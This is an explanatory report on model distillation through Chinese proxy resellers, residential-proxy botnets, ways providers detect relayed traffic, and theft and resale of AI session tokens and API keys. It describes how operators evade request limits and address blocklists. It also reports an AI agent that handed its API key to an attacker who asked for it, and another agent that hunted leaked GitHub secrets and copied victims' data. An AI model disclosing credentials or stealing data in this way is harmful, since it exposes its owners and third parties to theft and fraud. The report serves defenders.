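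Anthropic has since reported evidence of such a trade. It found that the Chinese AI company SenseTime trained on transcripts bought from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. It also found that MiniMax had set up a reselling service through a shell company. The service offered Anthropic and OpenAI models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own, so Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had built it to collect training data.

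A developer that buys old transcripts makes no requests to the provider. The provider sees only the original customers, who may be programmers asking ordinary questions, and no request limit can separate their use from the distillation that follows. Moonshot's relayed requests pose a similar problem, since real people wrote them for their own purposes.

Mixed traffic can also hide other uses. Anthropic examined one account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days and found that it was relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of those customers spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Another operator used Chinese resellers to run fake personas on more than 20 dating apps, an operation that produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. A provider that looks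 only at volume cannot distinguish a dozen customers each making 50 requests a day from one customer making 600.

Few operators run the whole business. Qian describes transfer stations that sit between customers and separate suppliers of accounts, phone numbers, payment cards and forged or borrowed identities. When a provider closes one station, the station's suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can open within hours.

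### Other ways in

In their September 2026 advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI describe other access routes besides transfer stations. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have used variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Besides the providers' own APIs, the companies used cloud platforms, routing services and shared premium subscriptions.

Some of these routes distort what a limit measures. Routing services automatically obscure information about the user, according to the agencies, and a large one may look to the provider like a single very large customer with a legitimate reason for heavy use. A team that shares a subscription can look like one heavy user.

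The requests-per-account table covers only the accounts that a provider could see and link. If half of a campaign went through a cloud platform, the provider's count could miss that half.

### How far to trust the figures

The companies took these counts from their own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. Those records should reliably show how many requests a particular account made. It takes judgement to decide that thousands of accounts belong to one campaign, and more judgement to name the company behind it.

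Anthropic said it had attributed its February cases with high confidence, using internet addresses, information attached to requests, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, matched request information to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with MiniMax's public product plans. Such matches would be strong evidence, but readers can't verify them. A company has a good reason to withhold its indicators, since publishing them would show operators what to change.

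Shared infrastructure is weaker evidence, because a transfer station may serve competing developers at once. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Matching addresses or payment cards may therefore identify the reseller but not its customer.

OpenAI made a narrower claim, attributing a "core cluster" of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot. It said it did not know whether all the operators were a single actor. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company cited no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI also did not say how many of the 15,000 users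 had links to Moonshot or how many requests succeeded, so it would be wrong to treat all of those users as Moonshot's.

The technical part of the story has some outside support. Independent researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and recovered hidden reasoning by a related method, so the weakness was real. Their work does not show who exploited it in the July campaign, and it means that requests of this type can also come from security researchers. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's methods closely resembles OpenAI's, but the two companies and Google have agreed to share information about distillation, so their agreement on a culprit is not fully independent confirmation.

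Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said then that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial concerned the origin of one model and came before Anthropic's and OpenAI's September disclosures, so it does not address the later claim that Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude. PC Gamer reported that China's embassy called a similar accusation by the White House in April "pure slander".

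In their joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI contradict Moonshot, stating that the company trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's September account does not directly confirm this. It describes the campaigns as aimed at the Opus models, and the attempt on Fable it describes was made by Zhipu, which gave up.

US intelligence agencies may have evidence that the companies lack, but parts of the advisory are careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and run, so using it required no evasion. These mistakes don't disprove the main accusation, but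 they are a reason to be cautious about the details.

Accounts of the Alibaba case are also inconsistent. Free Press Journal wrote that, according to Anthropic's letter, the campaign was meant to help Qwen gain the abilities of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. In September Anthropic said it had seen no attempts against that model and named Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as the targets.

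The accusers also have their own interests. In the letter about Alibaba, Anthropic asked Congress to tighten controls on China's access to advanced chips and to penalise Chinese developers that distil US models. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* covered the complaint alongside lawsuits in which music publishers accuse Anthropic of training Claude on lyrics without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use. None of this shows that Anthropic's counts are wrong, but it does give the company a reason to publicise large cases involving Chinese competitors and to leave out smaller or less political ones.

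Qian's more substantive criticism is that the White House and Anthropic both described proxy networks as if a few Chinese laboratories had designed them for distillation, when the networks mostly serve people who want to use the models. If Qian is right, the size of a network is a poor measure of how much distillation passes through it. A transfer station with 20,000 accounts might use most of them to serve programmers and students. Anthropic's later findings on SenseTime and MiniMax bring its description closer to Qian's, because they show developers obtaining data from this wider market.

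Providers detected all the published cases, so the campaigns that are easiest to detect are probably over-represented. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and acted at the same times, while Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request. An operator who avoided such habits could run for longer and might never appear in a report. Even the low rates in the table may therefore be higher than those of the most careful campaigns.

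The two Alibaba counts give some idea of how much a provider can miss. Music Business Worldwide dates Anthropic's letter to the senators to 10 June, five days after the period it covered, so the company was counting a campaign that was still under way. If the 28.8 million was complete, at least 122 million of the later 151 million exchanges came after 5 June. Traffic would then have averaged about 2.2 million exchanges a day for eight weeks, against a peak of nearly 3 million. It may have grown that fast, or Anthropic may later have found millions of exchanges from the spring that it had not recognised when it wrote the letter.

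## Recognising requests sent through botnets and home connections

One pool of accounts in Alibaba's campaign connected through residential proxies, so its requests to Anthropic seemed to come from ordinary homes. A provider that could recognise relayed requests would have a clue that doesn't depend on what customers say about themselves. Recognising them is difficult because the home is usually real, and the people who live there may be customers too.

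### How a home device becomes a relay

Some relays are devices that attackers have broken into. Aisuru, a botnet first identified in August 2024, spread to at least 700,000 poorly secured routers, cameras and similar devices, according to journalist Brian Krebs's news site, Krebs on Security (2025). SocksEscort, a proxy service that an international police operation disrupted in March 2026, infected home and small-business routers, according to the IRS's *Authorities dismantle global malicious proxy service that deployed malware* (2026).

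Other devices relay traffic from the day their owners plug them in. Unbranded TV boxes that offer hundreds of subscription channels for a single payment often come with relay software or require the buyer to install it. Krebs on Security's *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (2026) describes Popa, a program that has run on millions of these boxes over four years. It registers the box with an operator, keeps an encrypted connection open and opens a network channel through that connection on demand. The box still plays films, so the owner has little reason to suspect anything.

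Some apps also contain relay code. Proxy companies pay app developers to include a ready-made package of code, called a software development kit (SDK). Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Spur, a company that tracks proxies, found such code in 42% of the apps available for LG smart TVs and in more than a quarter of those for Samsung TVs. Many SDK companies say they require the user's full consent, but this does little to stop botnet operators from installing an SDK on devices they have infected and collecting the commission.

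Finally, some people run a relay for money. For *Shining Light into the Tunnel*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) installed the software of three companies that pay users for spare bandwidth and recorded more than 116 million connections. The companies used the bandwidth only to relay proxy customers' traffic. Those customers sent spam to 2.29 million email addresses and made suspicious visits to government and military websites, activity that people sharing their bandwidth would hardly expect.

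It is hard to tell how many relays fall into each group. Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* counted 53 million relay addresses over 55 days in early 2026 and found signs of active malware at 15% of them. The owners of the rest may not have volunteered, since a malware scan may miss relay code that came with a TV box or an app. Where an address is shared, the malware may also be on a neighbour's device.

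### The path from customer to household

A proxy customer sends each request to the proxy company's gateway. The gateway chooses a home device that is online, often in a country the customer has picked, and passes the request to it. The device forwards the request to the target, so the only IP address visible to the target is the home's. The answer returns by the same route.

Customers can take a new address for every request or keep one for several minutes. Keeping an address looks more natural in a signed-in session, because few people change internet connections between questions.

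Relaying text costs very little. Researchers who bought proxy services in 2017 paid one company $25 a gigabyte. TechNadu's *Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets Operational Mechanics* reports that Maskify, which sells access to devices in the Kimwolf botnet, advertised a price of 30 cents a gigabyte. If a question and its answer take 20 kilobytes (an illustrative figure), a gigabyte carries 50,000 exchanges. Alibaba's campaign peaked at 3 million exchanges a day, which would have used 60 gigabytes and cost about $18 to relay at Maskify's price. Long coding sessions would use much more data, but the accounts would probably still cost more than the connections.

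### Why address limits and blocklists fail

In May 2026, the security organisation Qurium investigated a scraping campaign against websites it hosts and found the requests spread evenly over more than 1.4 million addresses. A per-address limit is useless against this. If an operator spread 3 million exchanges over 2 million homes, each home would send one or two a day, and no service could set a limit that low without refusing ordinary households.

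Lists of known bad addresses do little better. For *Resident Evil*, Mi, Feng and colleagues bought access to five proxy services and sent 62 million labelled requests through them to their own web servers, which recorded the address each request came from. They collected 6.18 million addresses and judged 95.22% of them to be residential. Public blocklists and threat-intelligence services had reported only 2.20%.

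The data are from 2017, and commercial lists have grown since. But lists go out of date because home IP addresses change and relays come and go as people switch devices on and off. hCaptcha, which sells tools for telling people from bots, says in *Are all residential proxy services criminal organizations?* (2025) that lists of residential proxies are stale almost immediately, and that an infected device may have a different address a few hours after it is listed.

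Chiapponi, Dacier and Thonnard (2023), in *Inside Residential IP Proxies*, proposed listing suspicious blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses instead. A block stays relevant longer than a single address, but listing it affects more households that have never had a relay.

Blocking every address on even a perfectly current list of relays would stop mostly legitimate requests. Cloudflare looked at active relay addresses over 24 hours and found that four out of five requests from them came directly from people's own devices (AminAzad, Vargas and Martinetti, *Using machine learning to detect bot attacks that leverage residential proxies*).

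### Aisuru, Kimwolf and Popa

The Aisuru botnet became known for flooding targets with traffic, which reached nearly 30 terabits a second in 2025. The outgoing traffic was heavy enough to disrupt service for uninfected customers of the same internet providers. By October its operators had updated the malware so that they could rent the infected devices to proxy companies, which attracts less attention and brings in steadier money. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the proxy-tracking company Synthient, told Krebs on Security that one proxy seller's pool matched the addresses he had already linked to Aisuru.

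Kimwolf's operators spread it by sending traffic through relays belonging to IPIDEA, a very large Chinese proxy network, to reach other devices in the same homes as the relays. A home router normally blocks connections from outside, but these relays were already inside the home network. Krebs on Security reported that Kimwolf had infected more than 2 million devices by January 2026.

Popa's case is more contentious because a listed company was involved. In June 2026, several security firms linked Popa to NetNut, a proxy service owned by the Nasdaq-listed Israeli company Alarum Technologies. Synthient had analysed Popa's code and seen devices forwarding NetNut customers' traffic. Alarum rejected the word "botnet", described the software as a way to share bandwidth, and said that NetNut emphasised consent and checked its customers. A NetNut executive whose earlier company had developed Popa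 said that company had sold the code years before and that NetNut did not run the infrastructure.

On 2 July the FBI announced that it had seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) reports that, as part of the operation, Google closed accounts NetNut had used to control devices, and Android's built-in protection disabled apps known to contain NetNut's code. Google estimated that the network had at least 2 million devices, and it treats NetNut and Popa as the same network. In one week in June, Google saw 316 separate groups of attackers use suspected NetNut relays. Alarum said it would cooperate with the investigation.

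### What the takedowns achieved

Qurium, which had been monitoring the NetNut network, saw active proxy traffic fall sharply as NetNut's domains were seized. But Qurium's *#Op NutCracker* reports that major parts of NetNut's infrastructure kept running, mainly in European data centres.

Earlier operations suggest that the trade recovers. In July 2025, Google and other companies disrupted Badbox 2.0, a related botnet of TV boxes, and somebody immediately registered several dozen new domains for controlling Popa. When Google acted against IPIDEA in January 2026, many customers moved to NetNut, and IPIDEA rebuilt its service by reselling other companies' relays. In March the US Justice Department dismantled the control servers of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which together had infected over 3 million devices, according to TechNadu's *4 Major Botnets Dismantled*.

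Seizing a domain cuts devices off from one operator without removing the software or repairing the weakness that let it in. The same device also often serves several proxy companies. IPinfo's *Why 79 Million Proxy IPs Don't Disappear After a Takedown* found 46% of residential proxy addresses in more than one company's pool. IPinfo has a commercial interest because it sells data about IP addresses, but hCaptcha had independently noticed the same overlap and traced dozens of brands to four underlying pools. Customers can also switch to other networks. Lumen's *Symbiotic parasites the modern proxy ecosystem* counts more than 20 botnets in the trade that regularly have over 100,000 victims a day.

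A takedown can still raise prices and interrupt campaigns for a while. It also gives AI providers a brief chance to investigate, because accounts that stopped sending requests or changed their pattern of IP addresses within hours of the seizure may have depended on NetNut.

### How much of the traffic reaches AI services

Nobody appears to have published what share of residential-proxy traffic goes to AI services, though Anthropic's cases show that some does. Most of the evidence about these networks, including the evidence on Aisuru and Popa, concerns scraping, advertising fraud and attempts to log in to other people's accounts.

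Synthient's *Who Are The Victims of Residential Proxies?* gives the most detailed breakdown, covering about 9.2 million domains and subdomains that proxy customers contacted in May. Streaming and media made up 41.0% of Popa's targets, and Synthient infers with moderate confidence that much of this traffic was scraping, automated activity and attempts to log in with stolen passwords. Advertising made up another 9.3%, and most of that was fraud. Google was among the heaviest targets, but its search and advertising businesses attract a lot of abuse, so this doesn't show how many requests went to Gemini.

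Many proxy companies now advertise their networks as a service for AI. Synthient thinks the companies overstate demand from AI and that these claims help their image. Their AI customers mostly scrape web pages, the same kind of activity that experts described to Krebs in connection with Aisuru.

The mix of traffic on a proxy network can change quickly. When Synthient examined IPIDEA's traffic in February, it consisted mainly of advertising fraud, attacks on home networks and attempts to get into email accounts. Synthient attributes such differences to single large customers. A distillation campaign might use very little of a proxy network's bandwidth and still be one of the largest an AI company has faced. The 60 gigabytes in the earlier example would be easy to overlook beside a day of video scraping. AI companies are therefore better placed than proxy researchers to measure the problem,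 if they can recognise relayed requests.

### Timing the replies

One way to recognise these requests is to time two replies that should come from the same place. A secure web connection begins with an exchange of messages under a protocol called TCP, which opens a connection between two machines. A second exchange, under TLS, sets up encryption between the sender and the service. A residential proxy usually makes its own TCP connection to the service but forwards the TLS messages without reading them, because it doesn't have the keys. The home device therefore answers the first exchange, and the distant customer answers the second.

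A server can measure how long each answer takes and subtract:

timing gap = TLS round trip − TCP round trip

Suppose the home is 30 milliseconds from the server and the proxy customer is another 200 milliseconds away by way of the gateway. The TCP reply takes 30 milliseconds, the TLS reply takes 230, and the gap is 200. If someone in the home connects directly, both replies take about 30 milliseconds and the gap is close to zero. (The figures are illustrative.)

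Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues tested this idea in *BADPASS*. They rented 22 machines in data centres around the world and had them contact one another directly and through four commercial proxy services. Over 110 days in 2022, they collected 92.7 million usable connections. The gap was 20 milliseconds or less for 97% of direct connections, but for fewer than 1% of those through any of the proxy services. With a threshold of 50 milliseconds, the test wrongly flagged 0.04% of direct connections and missed 1.93% of relayed ones. The test worked even when the client, the server and many of the proxy service's relays were in the same region.

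These results are probably better than a provider would get in practice. The direct connections ran between data centres, which have faster and steadier links than, for example, a phone on a train, and the researchers chose the threshold using the same data they used to measure its accuracy. Cloudflare also got good results from latency in its laboratory, but on the open internet it found many innocent connections with long delays. Satellite internet was one cause, because satellite companies use their own proxies to speed up connections.

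*CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) used a related test that compares network delays with the delay of messages to the browser. The gap exceeded 50 milliseconds in three of 210 direct measurements and in 86% of measurements through virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through another server. The error rate for direct connections, 1.4%, is about 36 times the rate in *BADPASS*, but three errors are too few to estimate it precisely. The test also misses people who use a VPN server near their home.

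The *BADPASS* test doesn't detect most VPNs, because they usually leave the TCP connection between user and server intact. Chiapponi and colleagues thought that proxy companies would find it hard to hide the gap, since they run only an app on other people's devices. Later research has disputed this, so the test will probably become less reliable as more providers adopt it. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) still describes the gap as often large enough to identify residential proxy traffic.

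Whether an error rate is tolerable depends on how much of the traffic is relayed. The table shows what proportion of flagged connections would be relayed if the two tests performed as they did in the studies. The shares of relayed traffic are illustrative, except for the one in five that Cloudflare found at active relay addresses. The last column also assumes that the *CalcuLatency* test catches home relays as often as it caught VPNs.

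| Share of connections that are relayed | Correct flags at the *BADPASS* rates | Correct flags at the *CalcuLatency* rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 99.8% | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 96% | 38% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 71% | 6% |

If a provider tested all its visitors at the higher error rate, most of the people it flagged would be innocent, but the test would still be useful on a group of accounts that already looked suspicious.

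### Browser details and patterns of use

A web page can collect details from a visitor's browser about its software, screen, fonts, languages, processor and clock. A proxy changes the visitor's IP address but not these details, so they may not match the apparent location. A visitor with an address in Ohio and a clock set to Shanghai time might be using a proxy, although travellers and recent immigrants can look the same. Operators who falsify the details often produce combinations that no real device has, such as a phone with a desktop computer's screen.

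Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FP-Inconsistent*, tested how well commercial services detect bots that use such disguises. They bought traffic from 20 sellers who advertised realistic visitors and gave each seller a different secret web address, so they knew every recorded visit came from a bot. Over three months in 2023 they received 507,080 requests. The detection services DataDome and BotD caught 55.44% and 47.07% of them, although the companies advertised accuracies of 99% and 99.5%.

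The researchers then wrote rules to flag inconsistent details. The rules caught about half of the requests that had got past each service, which would raise the detection rates to roughly 77% and 71%. They also flagged about 3% of real users. Most of the bots connected through networks that public lists associate with cloud companies, so the study tests browser disguises rather than home relays.

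This method can help protect a chat website, but it is of little use for an API, where the customer's program has no browser to check and requests from rented servers are normal. Timing tests also need care with API customers, because companies often route their own traffic through proxies for security.

Timing can also help identify relay addresses. Cloudflare noticed that they have distinctive bursts of activity and then go quiet, partly because a relay disappears when its owner closes the app. Many relays send too few requests for this pattern to show at a single address. Because customers sign in to an AI service, the service can also look at how one account moves between addresses. People often switch between home Wi-Fi and a mobile network, but few use a dozen households' connections in an afternoon.

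Relayed traffic may also differ in the size, direction and timing of its packets, the small units in which networks send data. Huang and colleagues trained a model to recognise relayed connections from their first five packets. It found 93.04% of them, and 92.87% of the connections it flagged were relayed. As with the timing tests, the second figure would be lower on a service where relayed traffic was rarer than in the test data. They built another model for the connection between the home device and the gateway, which is not visible to the target. Internet providers and company network managers could use this second model to find relays at their source.

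### Scoring each request

Cloudflare's system combines several of these clues. Its engineers stopped relying only on latency or on an address's behaviour, and trained a model that scores each request separately. The model can therefore block a relayed request but allow one made a second later by someone in the same home.

Some of the model's inputs come from the request alone, such as the browser named in it. Others summarise recent activity at the individual address, and the rest describe patterns across Cloudflare's whole network, such as the traffic from a particular internet provider. The engineers trained the model on requests they could label with high confidence. They checked it against known bots, attacks that customers had reported as missed, and the results of Cloudflare's other detectors. They then ran it on live traffic, without letting it affect any decisions, before turning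 it on for customers.

In tests that began in March 2024, the model identified more than 17 million addresses an hour as taking part in residential-proxy attacks. In one attack that Cloudflare had previously missed, bots tried to redeem vouchers on a customer's website, and the model correctly classified 95% of the requests. AminAzad and colleagues give no overall false-positive rate, so readers cannot work out how many ordinary visitors the model flagged. Checking a new model against a company's existing detectors is also a limited test, because the model can score well by repeating the detectors' mistakes.

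Cloudflare also did not report separate results for AI services. Its most common examples are requests to login pages, where thousands of attempts from different homes are suspicious in themselves. A relayed request to a chatbot may contain an ordinary question and come from an account that is already signed in, so Cloudflare's detection model would have less evidence for identifying it.

### How much firewalls miss

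hCaptcha gives a much bleaker picture of existing defences. It reported in 2025 that leading web firewalls and content delivery networks, which handle traffic on behalf of websites, caught less than 10% of requests in some attacks through residential proxies. hCaptcha sells a competing product and recommends it at the end of the same report. It does not name the firewalls or give figures for individual attacks, so nobody else can check the claim.

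The results in *FP-Inconsistent* make low detection rates plausible for particular attacks. BotD caught none of the requests from three of the 20 sellers, and both services caught only about 3% of those from another. But each caught around half of the traffic overall. The comparison is loose because these are specialist bot detectors and most of the bots did not use home connections. Still, the results show that detection rates can vary widely between attackers, so a company that picked out the worst cases could truthfully report almost any low number.

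Cloudflare's 95% is biased the other way, because the company chose to publicise a success. A provider deciding between products would learn more by buying proxy access itself, as Mi's and Chiapponi's teams did, and sending labelled requests through it to its own service. It could then count how many each product missed. To measure false positives, it would also need a group of customers it knew to be genuine, including people on mobile, satellite and shared connections.

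### Households with a flagged address

Google warns that people whose devices relay strangers' traffic may find their own traffic flagged or blocked as a result. They often can't tell why. Krebs points out that finding the responsible device requires monitoring the home network, which most people, and probably many security experts, don't know how to set up. Synthient runs a web page where visitors can check whether their IP address has appeared among known relays, but the page can't identify the device.

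People who have no relay can have the same trouble. In hCaptcha's example, 100 customers of an internet provider share one address, and one of them has an infected device. Blocking the address would shut out the other 99 and might not stop the attacker, who could be using a different relay by then. As with per-address limits, this would most affect people in countries with few addresses.

This is a reason for an AI service to treat individual requests or sessions as suspicious, and to let any mark against an address expire within hours. When a family's new TV box starts relaying traffic, a subscriber who has used the same laptop from that home for two years is probably still the same person. A new account at that address deserves a closer look, especially if its replies take 200 milliseconds longer than those from the household's own devices.

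## Protecting sessions and API keys from takeover

An operator who relays requests through other people's home internet connections still needs accounts to send them from. Registering accounts takes time and leaves traces, whereas a stolen session or API key gives the operator use of a genuine account with a payment card and history. A provider can make stolen credentials less useful and try to detect when someone other than the owner starts using an account.

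### Why a stolen token is enough

A service checks the password and any second factor, such as a code from a phone, only when a customer signs in. Someone who copies the session token to another computer can use the session without passing those checks.

Passkeys replace passwords with a secret key on the user's device. Okta, which sells sign-in software, notes that they make passwords harder to exploit but don't stop an attacker from using a stolen session token. Changing the password helps only if the service also ends open sessions. API keys usually involve no second factor, because programs use them with nobody present to type a code.

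The thief also gets any higher limits and good reputation the owner has built up. A key stolen from a customer in Google's highest tier comes with that tier's larger allowance and no 30-day wait. If the owner uses only a tenth of the monthly allowance, the thief can use the rest, and the owner may never see an error. The account's good record also makes the provider less suspicious, and Anthropic notes that anything the thief does looks at first like the owner's work.

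### Where thieves get tokens

Many stolen tokens come from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords, cookies and keys from an infected computer. Criminals sell this data in bundles and give some away to attract subscribers. Okta examined a free bundle posted on the messaging app Telegram on 2 August 2026, with data from 5,871 infected machines. It found 561 Anthropic session tokens from 404 of the machines, and 164 of those tokens had not expired. It also found 2,937 encrypted sign-in tokens, most of them from OpenAI.

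Okta concluded that most of the machines held session tokens for AI services, but this depends on counting Google tokens as AI tokens. Google uses the same sign-in for all its services, so the 4,144 machines with Google tokens include those of people who use Google only for email. About 7% of the machines held Anthropic tokens. Okta also used expiry dates to judge whether tokens were valid, but a service may cancel a token before it expires. The bundle contained 24 working API keys for AI services.

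Some criminals target people looking for cheap AI access. Anthropic found websites where they offered discounted access to several models and persuaded visitors to install malware disguised as popular AI tools, including Claude Code. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold "Claude" access that actually connected customers to a different model. It also stole those customers' Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers.

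Malicious browser extensions are another risk, though the best-documented ones took conversations rather than session tokens. According to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), Microsoft found an extension with more than 600,000 installs that collected people's ChatGPT and DeepSeek chats, which often contained passwords or keys. In a summary of its annual security report, Microsoft (2026) counts nearly 900,000 installs of malicious AI-assistant extensions, which may include the same one. An extension with permission to read cookies could take session tokens directly, but neither figure shows that these extensions did.

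Phishing sites can steal a session by relaying a real sign-in. The victim types a password and sign-in code into a copy of the sign-in page, and the attacker's server passes them to the real service. The service returns a session token, which the attacker keeps. Passkeys block this attack because the browser uses each one only on the website it belongs to. They don't block device-code phishing, in which the attacker persuades the victim to visit the real sign-in page and enter a code that approves the attacker's device. Anthropic found a suspected Russian espionage group using this method against Microsoft 365 accounts.

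Developers also publish keys by accident when they leave them in code. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* (2026) reports that GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, counted over 1.2 million secrets for AI services in public code on GitHub in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. The count includes keys that may no longer work.

Truffle Security tested the credentials it found in a large collection of public GitHub code gathered by August 2025, and 543,699 still worked. The largest group was 69,041 Google keys with access to Gemini, according to Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue*. The median working credential had been public for more than two years. Microsoft's suit over stolen Azure OpenAI keys also involved carelessly exposed credentials, which the thieves had collected from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against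 threat actors abusing AI services*.

Many companies route their AI requests through a gateway, a program that holds the keys for several providers. Microsoft (2026) described attackers breaking into exposed gateways and searching them for keys. One such break-in can yield a whole company's credentials.

### LLMjacking and what it costs

The cloud security company Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" in May 2024 for the use of stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. It estimated that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) explains that this figure was a modelled worst case, not an actual bill.

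By September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* put the potential loss to a victim above $100,000 a day. Attackers had begun using stolen credentials to switch on models that victims had not enabled. Some resold the access to people in sanctioned countries or people AI services had banned.

Three later cases include both a cost and a duration.

| Victim | Cost | Duration | Average per hour |
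|---|---|---|---|
| A company in Sysdig's 2024 report | $30,000 | Three hours | $10,000 |
| Three developers in Mexico, February 2026 | $82,000 | Two days | About $1,700 |
| METR, March 2026 | About $600,000 in free credits | Three weeks | About $1,200 |

In the first case, from Sysdig (2024), a full day at the reported rate would have cost $240,000, more than either of the company's worst-case estimates. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia reports that the developers in Mexico normally paid $180 a month and said Google had not offered to reduce the $82,000 bill.

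METR is a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind an app that was supposed to require a Google sign-in. A fault in the app, which the researcher had built with AI, silently turned off the sign-in check. An attacker found the site, asked an agent for its API key and received it.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes another theft that lasted about three weeks. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys while breaking into several companies. They used one key to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, and to work on a shop for stolen payment cards. Because the thieves used the access themselves, a provider looking only for signs of resale might have missed the theft.

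Resale can use up an allowance much faster. *Token Jacking*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes thieves who added stolen credentials to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges.

Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, almost 1,700 a second, before throttling slowed the traffic. CrowdStrike thought many of the requests came from the attacker's own customers.

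Victims and security companies chose to publish these cases, so they are weak evidence of the typical loss. In Microsoft's summary, identity and credential abuse made up 10% of the attack activity that Microsoft observed against AI systems on its Azure cloud, compared with 52% for malicious links. That share gives some idea of how common the problem is, but it doesn't measure losses, and a single successful theft can cost more than thousands of failed attempts.

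### What Bizarre Bazaar measured

Reports on stolen AI access often cite the 35,000 "attack sessions" of Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a campaign that ran for about 40 days from December 2025. mrdecentralize's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* explains that Pillar Security recorded these sessions on honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers. The sessions averaged about 875 a day, which a few automated scanners could easily produce. None of them was a customer's signed-in session, and the total doesn't measure how many organisations lost money.

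The campaign also dealt largely in exposed endpoints, model servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Its operators scanned for these servers, tested them and sold access through a marketplace that advertised more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40–60%. They also checked API keys, so some of the access may have involved stolen credentials. The case is good evidence of a resale market but reveals little about session hijacking.

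Sysdig's 2026 figures have a similar limitation. Clark cites about 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a program that runs AI models on the user's own hardware and requires no sign-in by default. In June, Sysdig watched someone use one of these servers to power an automated hacking tool. These servers have no token to steal, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's request limits don't apply to them. Their owners need to add a sign-in.

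### How quickly thieves use exposed keys

In November 2026, Microsoft described an AI agent that searched GitHub for exposed secrets and found one. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was copying data from a cloud service where a victim stored secrets. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) adds that when some of the agent's requests failed, it corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help.

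The stolen secret was a credential for a business application, not an AI key. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five minutes describe one incident and are not an average. They are also measured from the start of the search, when the secret could already have been public for years.

It is better to measure the time from when the key becomes public. In an experiment reported by Cyber Security News, researchers deliberately exposed cloud keys, and attackers began testing them within 9 to 17 minutes. A developer who notices the mistake the next morning is probably too late. But a large number of old keys still work, which suggests that thieves miss many of them or don't bother to use them.

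### Short-lived tokens

The simplest way to reduce the value of a stolen token is to make it expire soon. Many services issue an access token that lasts from a few minutes to an hour, along with a refresh token that the software uses to get a new access token. If a criminal sells a bundle of stolen data a week after collecting it, the access tokens in it will have expired.

The refresh token lasts longer, and infostealers can take it too. A service can respond by rotating refresh tokens, replacing the token each time the software uses it. If a thief copies a refresh token and uses it before the owner's software does, the service gives the thief a new token and cancels the old one. When the owner's software later presents the old token, the service can detect that two parties have held it and end the session for both.

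This fails if the owner doesn't come back. If they stop using a chatbot for a month, nobody presents the old token, so the thief can keep using the session for that month. The service can also set a maximum length for the whole session, after which everyone has to sign in again. A shorter maximum leaves a thief less time but interrupts honest users more often.

API keys are harder to replace because they may be in several programs at once. Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure* (2026) explains that a new key can require changes to code, deployment systems and shared settings, so companies delay replacing old ones. Okta and Unit 42 recommend moving from permanent keys to short-lived tokens where possible.

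### Tying a credential to a device

A device-bound credential works only with a secret key that stays on one device, so an attacker who copies only the token can't use it. There are three main versions.

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) protect browser sessions. At sign-in, the browser creates a pair of keys, gives the public one to the service and keeps the private one, preferably in a security chip that doesn't let software copy it. The service issues a cookie that lasts only a few minutes. To renew it, the browser has to use the private key to sign a fresh challenge from the service. A thief who copies the cookie can use it until it expires but can't get another.

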